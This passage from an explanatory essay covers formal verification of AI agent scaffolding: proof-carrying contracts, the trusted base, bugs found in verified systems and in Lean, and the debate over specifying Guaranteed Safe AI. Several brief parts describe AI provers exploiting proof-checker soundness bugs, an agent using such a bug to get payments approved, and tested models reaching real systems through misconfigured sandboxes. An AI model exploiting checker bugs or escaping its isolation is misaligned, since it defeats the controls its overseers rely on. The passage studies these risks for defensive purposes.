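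Proofs are more useful where the right rule is hard to find. It is easy to state that a self-driving car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which braking or accelerating would lead to a crash. Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that no safe gate with the same view and transition models can admit a call whose obligation is false. If no program can decide all the obligations, any safe fixed rule must refuse some safe calls. But the Airlock also refuses safe calls whenever the agent fails to find a proof.

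It is unclear how often that would happen. The budget obligations are simple arithmetic, which existing tools can prove automatically. Harder ones may take too long, since even the AI prover EasyProver often failed to find a proof within 30 minutes. A customer waiting for a refund won't accept such delays, and the proof would have to cover everything that could change in the meantime. A policy engine requires nothing from the agent. If it reads the shop's database at the moment of the call, it also doesn't need to account for possible changes since an earlier read.

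The Airlock also requires more work from the people who write the contract. They need a transition model for every tool, including outside changes, and a proof for the control step. Someone writing a Cedar policy can skip this, but then the only proof is that the engine applies the policy, not that the calls it permits are safe.

### When the records match the world

The commitment theorem is about the state, which consists of records and readings. To reach a conclusion about actual money, hotels and visas, Ciliberto and colleagues add fidelity and adequacy. They show how to establish both for a payment ledger.

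Before the Airlock pays for a hotel room that costs up to 1,000 euros, it writes an entry for 1,000 in the ledger. Only then does it ask the payment provider for a virtual card with this limit. The actual charge is at most the card's limit, which is at most the ledger entry. Adding up all the entries gives:

```
actual charges  ≤  card limits  ≤  ledger total  ≤  2,000
```

The first two inequalities establish fidelity, and the last one is the budget clause. Together they show that the family never pays more than 2,000 euros. The order of the steps matters because if the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, the agent could book another hotel while the first charge was still on its way. The entries also depend on the provider's behaviour. If it lets merchants exceed a card's limit by 5%, the entry for a 1,000-euro card has to be 1,050. Because the entries cover late charges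 too, the 2,000-euro budget still holds after the contract has closed, as long as no new cards are issued and the provider enforces the old cards' limits.

A record of a booking confirmation may mean that the booking service once confirmed the room, or that the hotel is still holding it. The first stays true even if the hotel later cancels. If the goal requires only the first, the agency could prove it and collect 300 euros for a room the hotel is no longer holding.

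Isolation matters for the same reason as in the refund proof. If the agent could pay by card directly, the ledger would no longer cover every charge. Data can still leak even if the Airlock checks every tool call, because an agent that runs on an outside company's language model sends that company everything it sees. The travel contract hides the passport's contents from the agent, and therefore from the company.

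For each assumption, Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record whether they have a proof, who is responsible for keeping it true, what reduces the risk of failure, and which risks they accept. The record shows whom to ask when, for example, the payment provider changes its rules, but it doesn't make the assumptions true.

### Risks that remain

A contract can also leave out something important. Ciliberto and colleagues describe one that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. The researchers suggest using AI agents to search for such outcomes and show them to the parties before they sign, but haven't tested this.

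The paper's theorems cover one agent under one contract, so they don't yet cover a travel agent that hires another agent to get the visa. A planned second paper is meant to cover subcontracts and several agents that share resources.

Binding agreements can also harm people outside them. Two companies that don't trust each other might use an Airlock to enforce a price-fixing deal, and a threat becomes more credible if whoever makes it can't back out. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts could require additional approval or disclosure, but leave open who should decide which contracts to allow.

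## What must still be trusted after a proof

The Airlock's guarantees assume a sound proof checker and an isolated agent, and the proofs in earlier sections make similar assumptions. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to say something true about the running system. For the refund function, which Dafny proved correct, it includes these layers:

| Layer | In the shop | What a fault does to the guarantee |
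| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof checker | Dafny and the SMT solver behind it | The theorem may be false, although the code may still happen to be right |
| Compiler and runtime | The program that translates Dafny code, and the libraries the result needs | The theorem holds for the source code, but the machine runs something else |
| Operating system and hardware | Kernel, processor, memory, disk | Stored totals can change without any instruction from the wrapper |
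| Unverified neighbours | Parser, database driver, payment client | The wrapper receives or sends something other than what its contract assumes |
| Deployed configuration | Passwords, network rules, the version in use | A premise of the theorem is false, so the theorem doesn't apply |

The specification belongs to the trusted base too, since a proof can't show that it asks for the right thing.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

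Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when a server crashes. The researchers read the code and specifications, ran the systems with simulated network and disk errors, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

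| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the proved part and the operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted any program if the prover crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a repeated request to take effect twice |
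| The proved protocols | 0 | |

One of the bugs in Verdi's shim could easily occur in an agent's scaffolding. The shim used spaces and newlines to separate commands but also accepted them inside a client's data, so a client could hide a second command in the first. Suppose the refund tool sends its requests to a payment service as lines of text and copies the customer's note into them unchanged. If the note contained a newline followed by another refund request, the payment service might issue two refunds when the wrapper had approved only one.

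The build-tool bug is worrying because IronFleet, like the refund function, relies on Dafny. The tool read Dafny's output only as far as the error count, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. The IronFleet package also combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash. With both faults present, the tool would accept a program that asserted "false" and build it without a warning.

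Another crash in Verdi came from code generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each missing log entry and ran out of stack memory when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover memory use, just as the earlier refund proof didn't cover 32-bit integers.

Fonseca and colleagues explain the absence of protocol bugs by redundancy. A proved component can violate its proved properties only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and a fault in the specification or verifier hides exactly that mistake. In the shim, a single error is enough to cause a bug. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim bugs. In four unverified systems, by contrast, the researchers counted 12 protocol bugs among 555 bug reports from one year. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger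 and have many more users.

Three prototypes are a small sample. The study also excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers, so it can't show that those layers are safer than the shim.

### Where a verified compiler went wrong

CompCert, the verified C compiler, has had much more practical use, including for flight control software. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. Fonseca and colleagues put the number of bugs in CompCert as a whole at 11, so those must have been in the unverified parts.

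*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines the assumptions behind CompCert's proof, covering the official version and two extended ones. None of the problems it describes was in the verified parts. Two were bugs in the step that prepares the C program for the verified stages. In one, two variables had the same name, and the compiler measured the wrong one and reserved three bytes instead of four.

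Most of the bugs were at the other end, where unverified code expands the final instructions and prints them as assembly text:

- The version for the KVX processor printed "and" where the program needed "nand", which gives the opposite result for every bit.
- On four types of processor, a routine for copying memory handled a case of overlapping registers wrongly. The compiler then produced incorrect code without reporting an error.
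- The descriptions of some instructions omitted registers that those instructions overwrite. This probably did no harm, because CompCert kept no lasting data in those registers. But a programmer could have added an optimization that did, and every proof would still have passed.

Monniaux and Boulmé blame ordinary engineering problems, such as long lists of cases without systematic tests and two files that people had to keep consistent by hand. They also think academics pay too much attention to other parts of the trusted base, such as the translation from the proof assistant into executable code, where Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs that affected CompCert. This suggests that the shop should carefully test the few lines that turn the wrapper's decision into a payment request.

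CompCert also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds. In theory, a correctly proved optimization could therefore delete a program's check for a failed request. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimization that does this.

### A fuzzer against proved Lean code

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

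The tester removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because the agent might have given up early if it had known about the proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 executions. It found no memory errors in the proved code but found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, and it computed this sum with 64-bit numbers. For the largest possible n, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more data than fits in them. This overflow, the same kind as in the refund wrapper, affected every version of Lean up to that time.

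The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything. The parser read a size from the file's header and tried to allocate that much memory. A 156-byte file with a header that gave a size of several exabytes could crash the program. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the size in the header with the size of the actual file.

The proofs explain only part of the clean result. Lean rules out most memory errors in any program written in it, even one without theorems, and Claude praised the type system in its assessment. The tools in this test also mainly detect crashes and memory errors, so they would probably miss a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing. The round-trip theorem rules out this error for data that lean-zip compressed.

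### How Lean came to accept false theorems

The bugs in lean-zip left its theorems true. Later in 2026, two other faults let Lean accept false ones.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean marking a tiny, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct (Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). The problem came from a function that extracts part of a string, not from the kernel, the small program that checks Lean's proofs. Lean has a logical definition of this function and a separate compiled version for speed. If the starting position was extremely large, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

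Such a mismatch normally couldn't affect a theorem, but Lean's `native_decide` command lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code. A proof could therefore show that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean users had reported similar mismatches before. *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)* (cmlsharp, 2025) describes a case where the sum of 1, 2 and 3 is 6 by definition but 0 in compiled code. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) proves a contradiction from a 64-bit number.

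Trail of Bits doesn't report whether an independent checker caught the false proof. The problem was visible in Lean's own list of the axioms behind the theorem, which included an extra axiom for the compiled result. A checker that permits only Lean's three standard axioms should therefore reject the proof.

The other fault, in July, was in the kernel itself. Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the kernel had skipped a check on certain data types. Lean's normal front end would have caught the error, but a program could send the faulty definition straight to the kernel.

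Independent checking only partly helped. In a forum post in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account. The checker nanoda, written separately in Rust, did make the check that the official kernel missed. However, the false proof exploited the kernel's bug together with an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda, which its maintainers had already fixed in the newest version. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for this part was copied from the kernel's into another language.

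These cases weaken a common argument for trusting proof checkers. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug per year in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. They weren't very worried, since CompCert's developers wouldn't exploit such a bug on purpose and were unlikely to do so by accident. But an AI prover tries a huge number of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts, so it may exploit a bug without anyone intending it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said after the July incident that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (Openwall (2026)).

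A bug in the proof checker is most dangerous when the prover can gain from exploiting it. In the travel contract, the Airlock pays for a hotel if the agent's proof passes, so an agent that found such a bug could use it to book any hotel.

### Isolation is usually an assumption

The refund proof assumes that all changes to the orders go through the wrapper, but can't show that they do. If the agent finds another way into the database, the theorem is still true, but it no longer protects any money, and a more careful proof of the wrapper wouldn't help.

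The proof of a verified kernel such as seL4 can cover part of the isolation, but only for the permissions an administrator has set. If those permissions let the agent's process reach the database, a correct kernel will allow the connection.

In 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that models under test had reached real systems through misconfigured environments. Ordinary software mostly uses the connections its programmers wrote into it, so an open network route may go unnoticed for years. An agent that writes its own commands can find and use such a route during its first task.

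The shop can replace its broad assumption with narrower ones that are easier to check. It could give the wrapper its own database account and remove every other account's right to change the orders. The theorem would then depend on the database enforcing its permissions, nobody else having the wrapper's password, and no administrator being able to grant new rights unnoticed.

### Making the trusted base smaller

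One way to reduce what must be trusted is to keep the proof checker small. Ringer and colleagues limit their survey to proof assistants that meet the de Bruijn criterion, meaning they produce a complete proof object that a small kernel can check, so people don't need to trust the search program, solver or AI that found the proof. Dafny instead relies on another verifier, Boogie, which relies on the complex solver Z3, as Fonseca and colleagues point out. The refund function is simple enough that the shop could also prove it in Lean and avoid depending on Dafny's result alone.

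A second checker helps if it doesn't share the first one's bugs. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels and runs a public site where anyone can submit another. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean recommends a tool called comparator, which doesn't rely on the process that produced the proof. A few days before the Collatz case, a researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol found another kernel bug. According to Lean (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process could exploit it, so comparator was safe. The Collatz bug did affect comparator, and Lean notes that for bugs of this kind users also need an external checker such as nanoda. Both checkers must be up to date.

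*Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that ordinary tests of a kernel rarely find such bugs, because the bugs tend to occur in cases the developer never thought of. The project therefore also tries to verify a kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports a correctness proof for parts of one, and the work has already exposed a bug that could have let false theorems through.

With a verified compiler, most of the translation from source code to machine code no longer has to be trusted. CakeML, for example, goes further than CompCert by producing machine code directly, so there is no separate assembler to trust. But the compiler's proof and the program's proof must use the same interpretation of the source language. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, who prefers to compile with GCC and then check the output against the source. Heiser is concerned that CompCert's interpretation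 of C may differ from the one in seL4's proofs.

Where nobody can prove an assumption, the shop can still test it. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests the unverified parts against what the proved code expects from them. It duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and returns false system errors. It also gives the verifier programs that should fail, to make sure that it rejects them. The toolkit detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Similar tests for the shop, run on the deployed system or an exact copy of it, might be:

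- From inside the agent's sandbox, try to change a test order and to contact the payment provider. Both attempts should fail.
- Send two refunds of 50 euros at the same moment for a test order that has 50 euros left. Only one should succeed.
- Put the old overflowing comparison back into the refund function and start a build. The build should stop with an error.

The shop should repeat these tests after every change to the configuration, because a single new network rule can make an old result worthless.

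Even if every test passes, the server may be running a different version of the wrapper from the one Dafny checked. Remote attestation addresses this problem:

1. The shop builds the verified source code and records a cryptographic hash of the result, a short value that changes if the file does.
2. When the server starts, a protected part of its hardware computes the hash of the software it loads.
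3. The database sends the server a fresh random number. The hardware signs this number together with the hash, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The database accepts the wrapper's connection only if the signature is valid and the hash matches the recorded one.

The shop must now trust the hardware, its manufacturer's keys and the database's check. It must also trust the build process, unless other people can rebuild the same source and get the same hash. Attestation identifies the software without showing that it's correct, so a wrapper with an overflow would pass if its hash was on the list. The hash covers only what the hardware measures when the server starts. If an administrator later opens a route from the agent's sandbox to the database on another machine, the wrapper's attestation will still succeed.

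## Why stating the specification is often the hardest step

Even with a second proof checker, a verified compiler and remote attestation, we still have to trust the specification. If the refund contract specifies the wrong behavior, these measures only make the tool follow it more reliably. An engineer who starts from "the shop must not lose money on refunds" would probably need several attempts to arrive at the contract, even though it may look obvious by now.

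### Provable and still wrong

Here are five attempts, each of which adds a requirement to the one before:

| The specification requires | A tool that satisfies it | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid for every order | Refuses every call | The customer with the broken kettle gets nothing |
| Also: a call within the limit raises the order's total by exactly the amount | Updates A17 correctly, but overwrites all other orders with a copy from this morning | Today's refunds vanish from those orders, so customers can claim them again |
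| Also: no other order changes | Pays the logged-in customer, whoever owns the order | A stranger collects 50 euros |
| Also: the order belongs to the logged-in customer | Pays every owner who asks | A customer who dropped the kettle gets 50 euros |
| Also: the customer is entitled to the refund | Unclear | "Entitled" has no definition |

Each of the first four tools provably meets its specification, but the engineer cannot work out the next row from a successful proof. To find it, the engineer has to imagine a tool that satisfies every line of the current specification and would still upset the shop's owner.

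The last row depends on facts that aren't in the shop's database. The shop promises a refund for goods that arrive damaged, but it stores only when the parcel left and perhaps when it arrived. It could add a `damage_confirmed` field, which an employee sets after looking at a photo, and require the field to be true before a refund. The travel contract handled hotel quality the same way, with a recorded rating. The proof then covers only whether somebody set the field, not whether the goods were damaged. If the shop lets a language model set it, anyone who can get the model to do so can get a refund.

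The first row can also block refunds that the shop owes. Suppose the shop promises to reimburse postage when customers return damaged goods. A customer who returns everything in A17, an 80-euro order, and pays 6 euros for postage should get back 86 euros. A tool that provably keeps `refunded` at or below `paid` will refuse the last 6 euros. The invariant behind all the earlier refund proofs is therefore a simplification, and the shop has to account for postage separately or change the limit.

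### Where the gaps come from

A specification is often hard to state because nobody has decided yet what the code should do. Suppose the shop sells cups at 10 euros each, three for the price of two, and a customer who paid 20 euros for three cups returns one. The refund could be 10 euros (the listed price), 6.67 euros (a third of the payment) or nothing (because two cups cost 20 euros anyway). An employee at a counter would settle this on the spot, perhaps differently on different days. A formal contract needs one rule, and each rule has consequences. For example, at 6.67 euros per cup, a customer who returned all three cups one by one would get 20.01 euros, which is more than the 20 euros paid, so the limit would block the third refund over one cent.

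In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the formal methods research consultancy Galois, describes how clients react when he asks whether a specification should allow some behaviour. The client has never thought about it. Dodds explains that allowing it means permitting something else as well, but the client hasn't thought about that either and asks how long this is going to take.

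Other questions already have several conflicting answers. The shop's website might list a refund period of 90 days, while the training slides list 60 and the old code accepts 100 because someone extended the period one Christmas. All three may leave unclear whether the period starts with the order or the delivery. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) lists this kind of ambiguity first among the obstacles to formalising requirements. Dodds has asked clients for a specification and received two slides, a 7,000-page requirements document, or both. When his team reports that the system doesn't match the document, clients tend to answer that it doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. Dodds doesn't think informal documents are bad, since people can use them even when they are partly wrong, but a verifier can't fill in the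 gaps as human readers do.

Some harms can't be expressed in terms of the data that the code handles. One rule might be "do not disclose anything confidential", but the code that sends a reply has only a string of text and a customer number. Whether the text reveals a secret depends on who reads it and what they already know. "Your parcel went to the other address" is harmless for most customers, but not for one who shares the account with a suspicious spouse.

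The shop could specify a proxy, such as "no reply contains a 16-digit card number", but the model could still write the number out in words. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A proxy for harm may work well in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). The paper also considers a rule against advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but checking it would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

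The shop can do better with a rule about access, such as "the process that writes to customer c can read only c's records." This rule is precise, and ordinary code can enforce it. It protects other customers, but not the one with the suspicious spouse, because both addresses are in that customer's own records.

Side effects are hard to specify because nobody can list them all. A frame condition covers only the state that the contract names. A real refund also sends an email, uses some of the payment provider's quota, delays other calls, and may contribute to a fraud alert at the bank. A contract that banned every effect it didn't list would therefore ban the refund too. Dalrymple and colleagues mention research on very cautious conditions, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. An agent that met this condition might be safe, but it would also have no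 incentive to issue refunds.

Finally, a correct specification can go out of date when the shop starts a new promotion or changes its payment provider. Wayne's *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* describes two ways to keep a specification and a program consistent: developers can generate the program from the specification, or write it separately and prove that it matches, as the seL4 team did. Both methods need specifications that are less abstract than a free-standing one, and this makes them much harder to write. Without either method, somebody has to remember to update the specification.

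*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, claims that errors are at least as common in specifications as in code, but gives no figures. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, only 2 of which were in specifications. However, they studied research systems that the developers had set out to verify, so those specifications were probably better than most.

### Dodds's argument and the PDF project

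Dodds distinguishes difficult things from merely expensive ones. He imagines that aliens will destroy humanity unless it delivers a formally verified version of the GCC compiler within a year. This would take warehouses full of mathematicians, but he thinks it could be done for less than the cost of one series of Marvel films (2.2 to 2.4 billion dollars). If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody could start, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is. Dodds believes that for most systems a precise and coherent specification is impossible to write.

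He lists five characteristics that the most useful specifications often have. The refund limit has nearly all of them, while the rule about entitled customers has none:

| Characteristic | The refund limit | "Refund only entitled customers" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematically clean | It compares whole numbers | No formula defines "damaged on arrival" |
| Easy to reason about | A solver can prove things about it | Each unusual case needs a discussion |
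| Encapsulated, with a clear boundary around the system | All the data is in the shop's database | It depends on the kettle and on what the customer did |
| Broadly agreed upon | Yes, apart from the postage | Shops and customers argue about it |
| Stable under change | It survives a new database or a new model | It changes with the shop's terms |

His main example is PDF, which seems like an easy case because it has a well-maintained standard, many implementations and billions of documents. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the format in SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. The team worked closely with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard, and built DaeDaLus, a new language for describing document formats.

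The difficulty came from documents that break the standard. If a file doesn't open, users blame the PDF reader, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. If a file gives the wrong length for an image, for example, one reader may use the stated length while another looks for the marker at the end of the image data, and the two may display the file differently. In a large collection of PDFs, the team could classify some files as clearly good and others as clearly malicious, but most were in between.

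The resulting specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor defined what they should do. Matching them would have meant including every reader's repairs to malformed files, and a strict standard would have rejected many files that people open every day.

The parser in an agent's scaffolding could end up in the same situation. Suppose the model writes the field `amount` twice in one refund call, first with 50 and then with 500. Some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the gate and the tool use different parsers, a gate that allows refunds under 200 euros could approve 50, and the tool could then pay 500 on a large order. Unlike a PDF reader, though, the shop can reject the text and have the model write it again, so it can keep its format strict and therefore easy to specify.

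The PDF project is weaker evidence for Dodds's claim that some specifications can't exist. Web browsers also used to repair faulty pages in different ways, until the HTML standard specified how to handle the errors. The browser makers had to agree, but they didn't need new mathematics. The project shows that people hadn't agreed on what a PDF is. That is enough to stop a verification project, but they might still agree.

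### What practitioners find hardest

Dodds's account relies mostly on his own experience with clients. The interviews by Brugger and colleagues add a wider range of views. Their 30 participants came from 17 institutions, and 19 of them worked in Europe. Fourteen were students (mostly doctoral), 13 were senior researchers, and three were software developers or proof engineers. Only nine worked in industry, but 27 of the interviews covered at least one industrial project.

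Of the 29 people whose interviews they analysed, 12 named the proof itself as one of the hardest parts. Fewer people mentioned each particular difficulty with specifications:

- Seven said that requirements are hard to express formally.
- Five had trouble finding the right strength, so that a specification is worth proving but still feasible to prove.
- Four found it hard to be clear and accurate.
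- Four felt overwhelmed by the amount they had to write.

One person may appear in several of these counts, so their total would be misleading. Brugger and colleagues conclude that specifications are the bottleneck in some cases, and call even this surprising. Their study doesn't show that specifications are generally harder than proofs. One participant also said that "specifications are harder to understand than the code", which is a problem for anyone checking a specification by reading it.

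These interviews probably understate the difficulty. The most common projects involved algorithms, cryptography, security and systems code, which includes several areas where Dodds thinks specifications come naturally. A team that can't say what its software should do is unlikely to start using a verifier, so it wouldn't appear in a study of verifier users. The interviews also took place before the strongest AI provers existed. As proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications will make up a larger share of the remaining work, even if it doesn't get harder.

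The work of writing a specification is hard to separate from the work of proving that code meets it, because a small change to the specification can make the proof take much more work. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Dodds describes how his team verified cryptographic code for AWS, first for a fixed set of key sizes and then for keys of any size. The two theorems seem almost identical, but the second took nearly as much work again.

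Clients usually can't judge such choices, because they can't read the theorem they are paying for. In the AWS project, Galois wrote a page with 30 or 40 caveats to explain what the proofs meant. Dodds finds that caveats tend to disappear as a result passes from engineers to managers to the press office, until the company announces that its system has no bugs. Experts rely on summaries too. The seL4 proof compares the kernel's code with an abstract model. Dodds hasn't read this model in detail, and he guesses that most seL4 users haven't either.

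### Which parts of the scaffolding have clear specifications

For compilers, kernels and cryptographic code, the specification is comparatively clear. A compiled program must behave as its source code specifies, and an encryption function must match its published definition. Most of the effort for such systems went into proof, which took 20 person-years for seL4. But the specifications took work too. A compiler's specification needs a formal meaning for the whole source language, and Dodds points out that today's specification tools took half a century to develop.

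*It's the Specification, Stupid!* proposes sharing this effort. Engineers and academics would jointly write "big specifications" for components such as processors, kernels, databases and compilers, which many projects would reuse. The article estimates that 8 to 10 of these would take 100 to 120 person-years, or 10 to 15 each. If that is right, one such specification would take at least half as much effort as the proof of seL4.

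Partial specifications can be much easier to write. Rust's borrow checker guarantees that a program in the safe part of the language won't cause memory errors. This short specification applies to every such program, and programmers don't have to write it. A spending cap is just as easy to reuse, since `spent ≤ budget` makes sense for any agent that buys things. The proofs for 123 open-source libraries also used a simple property, that the code doesn't crash. However, these properties leave most of a program's behaviour unspecified.

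The scaffolding around a model contains both kinds of code:

| Part | What people can specify | What remains a matter of judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending cap and refund limit | The whole rule | The right amount |
| Parser for tool calls | Exactly which texts count as calls | Very little, if the parser rejects everything else |
| Path check | The file is inside an allowed directory | Which directories the agent needs |
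| Retries | At most one payment per key | Whether two requests mean the same refund |
| Permission rules | Which calls each rule allows | Who deserves a refund |
| Compression of long histories | A maximum length, and that the standing instructions survive | Which earlier remarks the model will need |
| Filter for confidential replies | Patterns such as card numbers | What counts as confidential |

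People can write a complete specification for code that compares numbers, identifiers or paths, but only fragments of one for code that has to deal with the meaning of a text. The refund limit, the parser and the retry logic, which protect the shop's money, are all in the easier half of the table. But the shop can't specify its support agent's main task, which is to treat complaints fairly.

### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

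Some researchers want formal guarantees for much more than a refund limit. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a family of approaches that they call Guaranteed Safe AI. Each has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
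- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The Airlock has the same structure, with its transition models as the world model and the constraint C as the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A prompt that tells the support agent to refund only genuine complaints is at level 2, because a black-box AI interprets it. The refund contract is at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. Level 4 specifications are logical rules that use neural networks for individual concepts, such as whether a photo shows damage. A level 7 specification would express everything people might want in every situation.

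They accept that specifications become harder to write as AI systems become more general, and suggest several ways to make progress:

- Start with easy cases, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.
- Specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can define correct object recognition for a self-driving car, but people can define safety for the car as a whole.
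- Learn the specification from data about human preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data fit more than one set of preferences, even in unlimited amounts.
- Use AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ.

They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That's a fair reply to someone who prefers another approach, but it doesn't make the specification any easier to write. A wrong specification may also do more damage when it comes with a proof, because people will trust the system more.

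Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified landing software for the Mars rover Perseverance, but this couldn't guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Dickson expects guarantees about rough approximations of the world at best, and only for short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a small chance of error in the world model at each step weakens the guarantee over time, as the aircraft's perception errors did.

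Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for property-based testing, makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He argues that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. He still supports formal methods as one of several approaches.

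*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Ammann, one of the 17 researchers, answers both critics. Ammann argues that engineers only need to define which states a particular system must avoid, not everything people value. Sometimes they can specify even less and just prove that a simple backup controller can still bring the system back to safety. The cloud computing contract that reserved enough money for a shutdown used this idea. Ammann also considers explicit specifications easier to examine than the principles a model picks up in training, but concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots because natural language is too open-ended.

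Much of the argument concerns machines that synthesise DNA, and the two sides often have different specifications in mind:

| Specification | Supporters | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk from any sequence the machine makes stays below a set limit | Dalrymple and colleagues, as Dickson quotes them | Dickson thinks this would require simulating human bodies |
| The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | Steve Omohundro, another of the 17, in a comment on Ammann's post | Someone has to decide which sequences are safe |
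| No protein of the virus can help it enter a human cell | Ammann | It also rules out some helpful gene therapies |

Hatfield-Dodds is probably right that proving arbitrary DNA harmless is far beyond current science. But Omohundro replies that he never proposed this, and that a biosafety board could draw up the list. Checking a sequence against a list is easy to specify and to prove. The board makes the difficult judgement, like the employee who confirms that a kettle is broken. Ammann's condition would leave less to a board, but it covers only viral infection. Dickson notes that DNA can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into human cells.

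In a comment under Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters change their claims, citing well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility and the world's need for rigorous guarantees for advanced AI when they discuss importance. He calls the programme "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair less than a year after the paper came out. By October 2026, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* had provided machine-checked theorems for a design of this kind, but no experiments with working agents, so his request still seems reasonable.

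Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system while it runs. This seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect when events no longer match it. The monitor for the taxiing aircraft did something similar when it stopped the system after estimates broke the assumption.

Omohundro expected AI to make theorem proving powerful and widely available, and recent results with AI provers largely support this. But they strengthen only the verifier. An AI prover could show that a synthesiser makes only what is on the approved list, but that wouldn't show that the list is safe. Dodds predicts that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "even Claude can't tell us what to want". Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but thought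 many of the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann is more optimistic and expects AI assistants to help experts write models and specifications, as long as people can still check the result.

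## Using language models to write specifications, and testing the result

Language models already draft specifications. AWS's access-control product can turn plain language into Cedar policies, and Specula's agents write their own TLA+ invariants. A proof checker rejects a bad proof no matter who wrote it, but no program can compare a specification with what the shop's owner had in mind. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) is named for the translation of informal wishes into checkable statements, and it treats the user as the only authority on whether the translation is right. Users have little time, so it helps to have tests that expose most bad specifications before anyone reads them.

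### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. We can estimate both from examples, even before any code exists:

1. Collect inputs with outputs that are known to be correct. The specification is sound on these examples if it accepts all of them.
2. Alter the outputs so that they become wrong. Completeness is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

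Lahiri illustrates this with a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for it in Dafny, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". In simplified notation, it has two lines:

```
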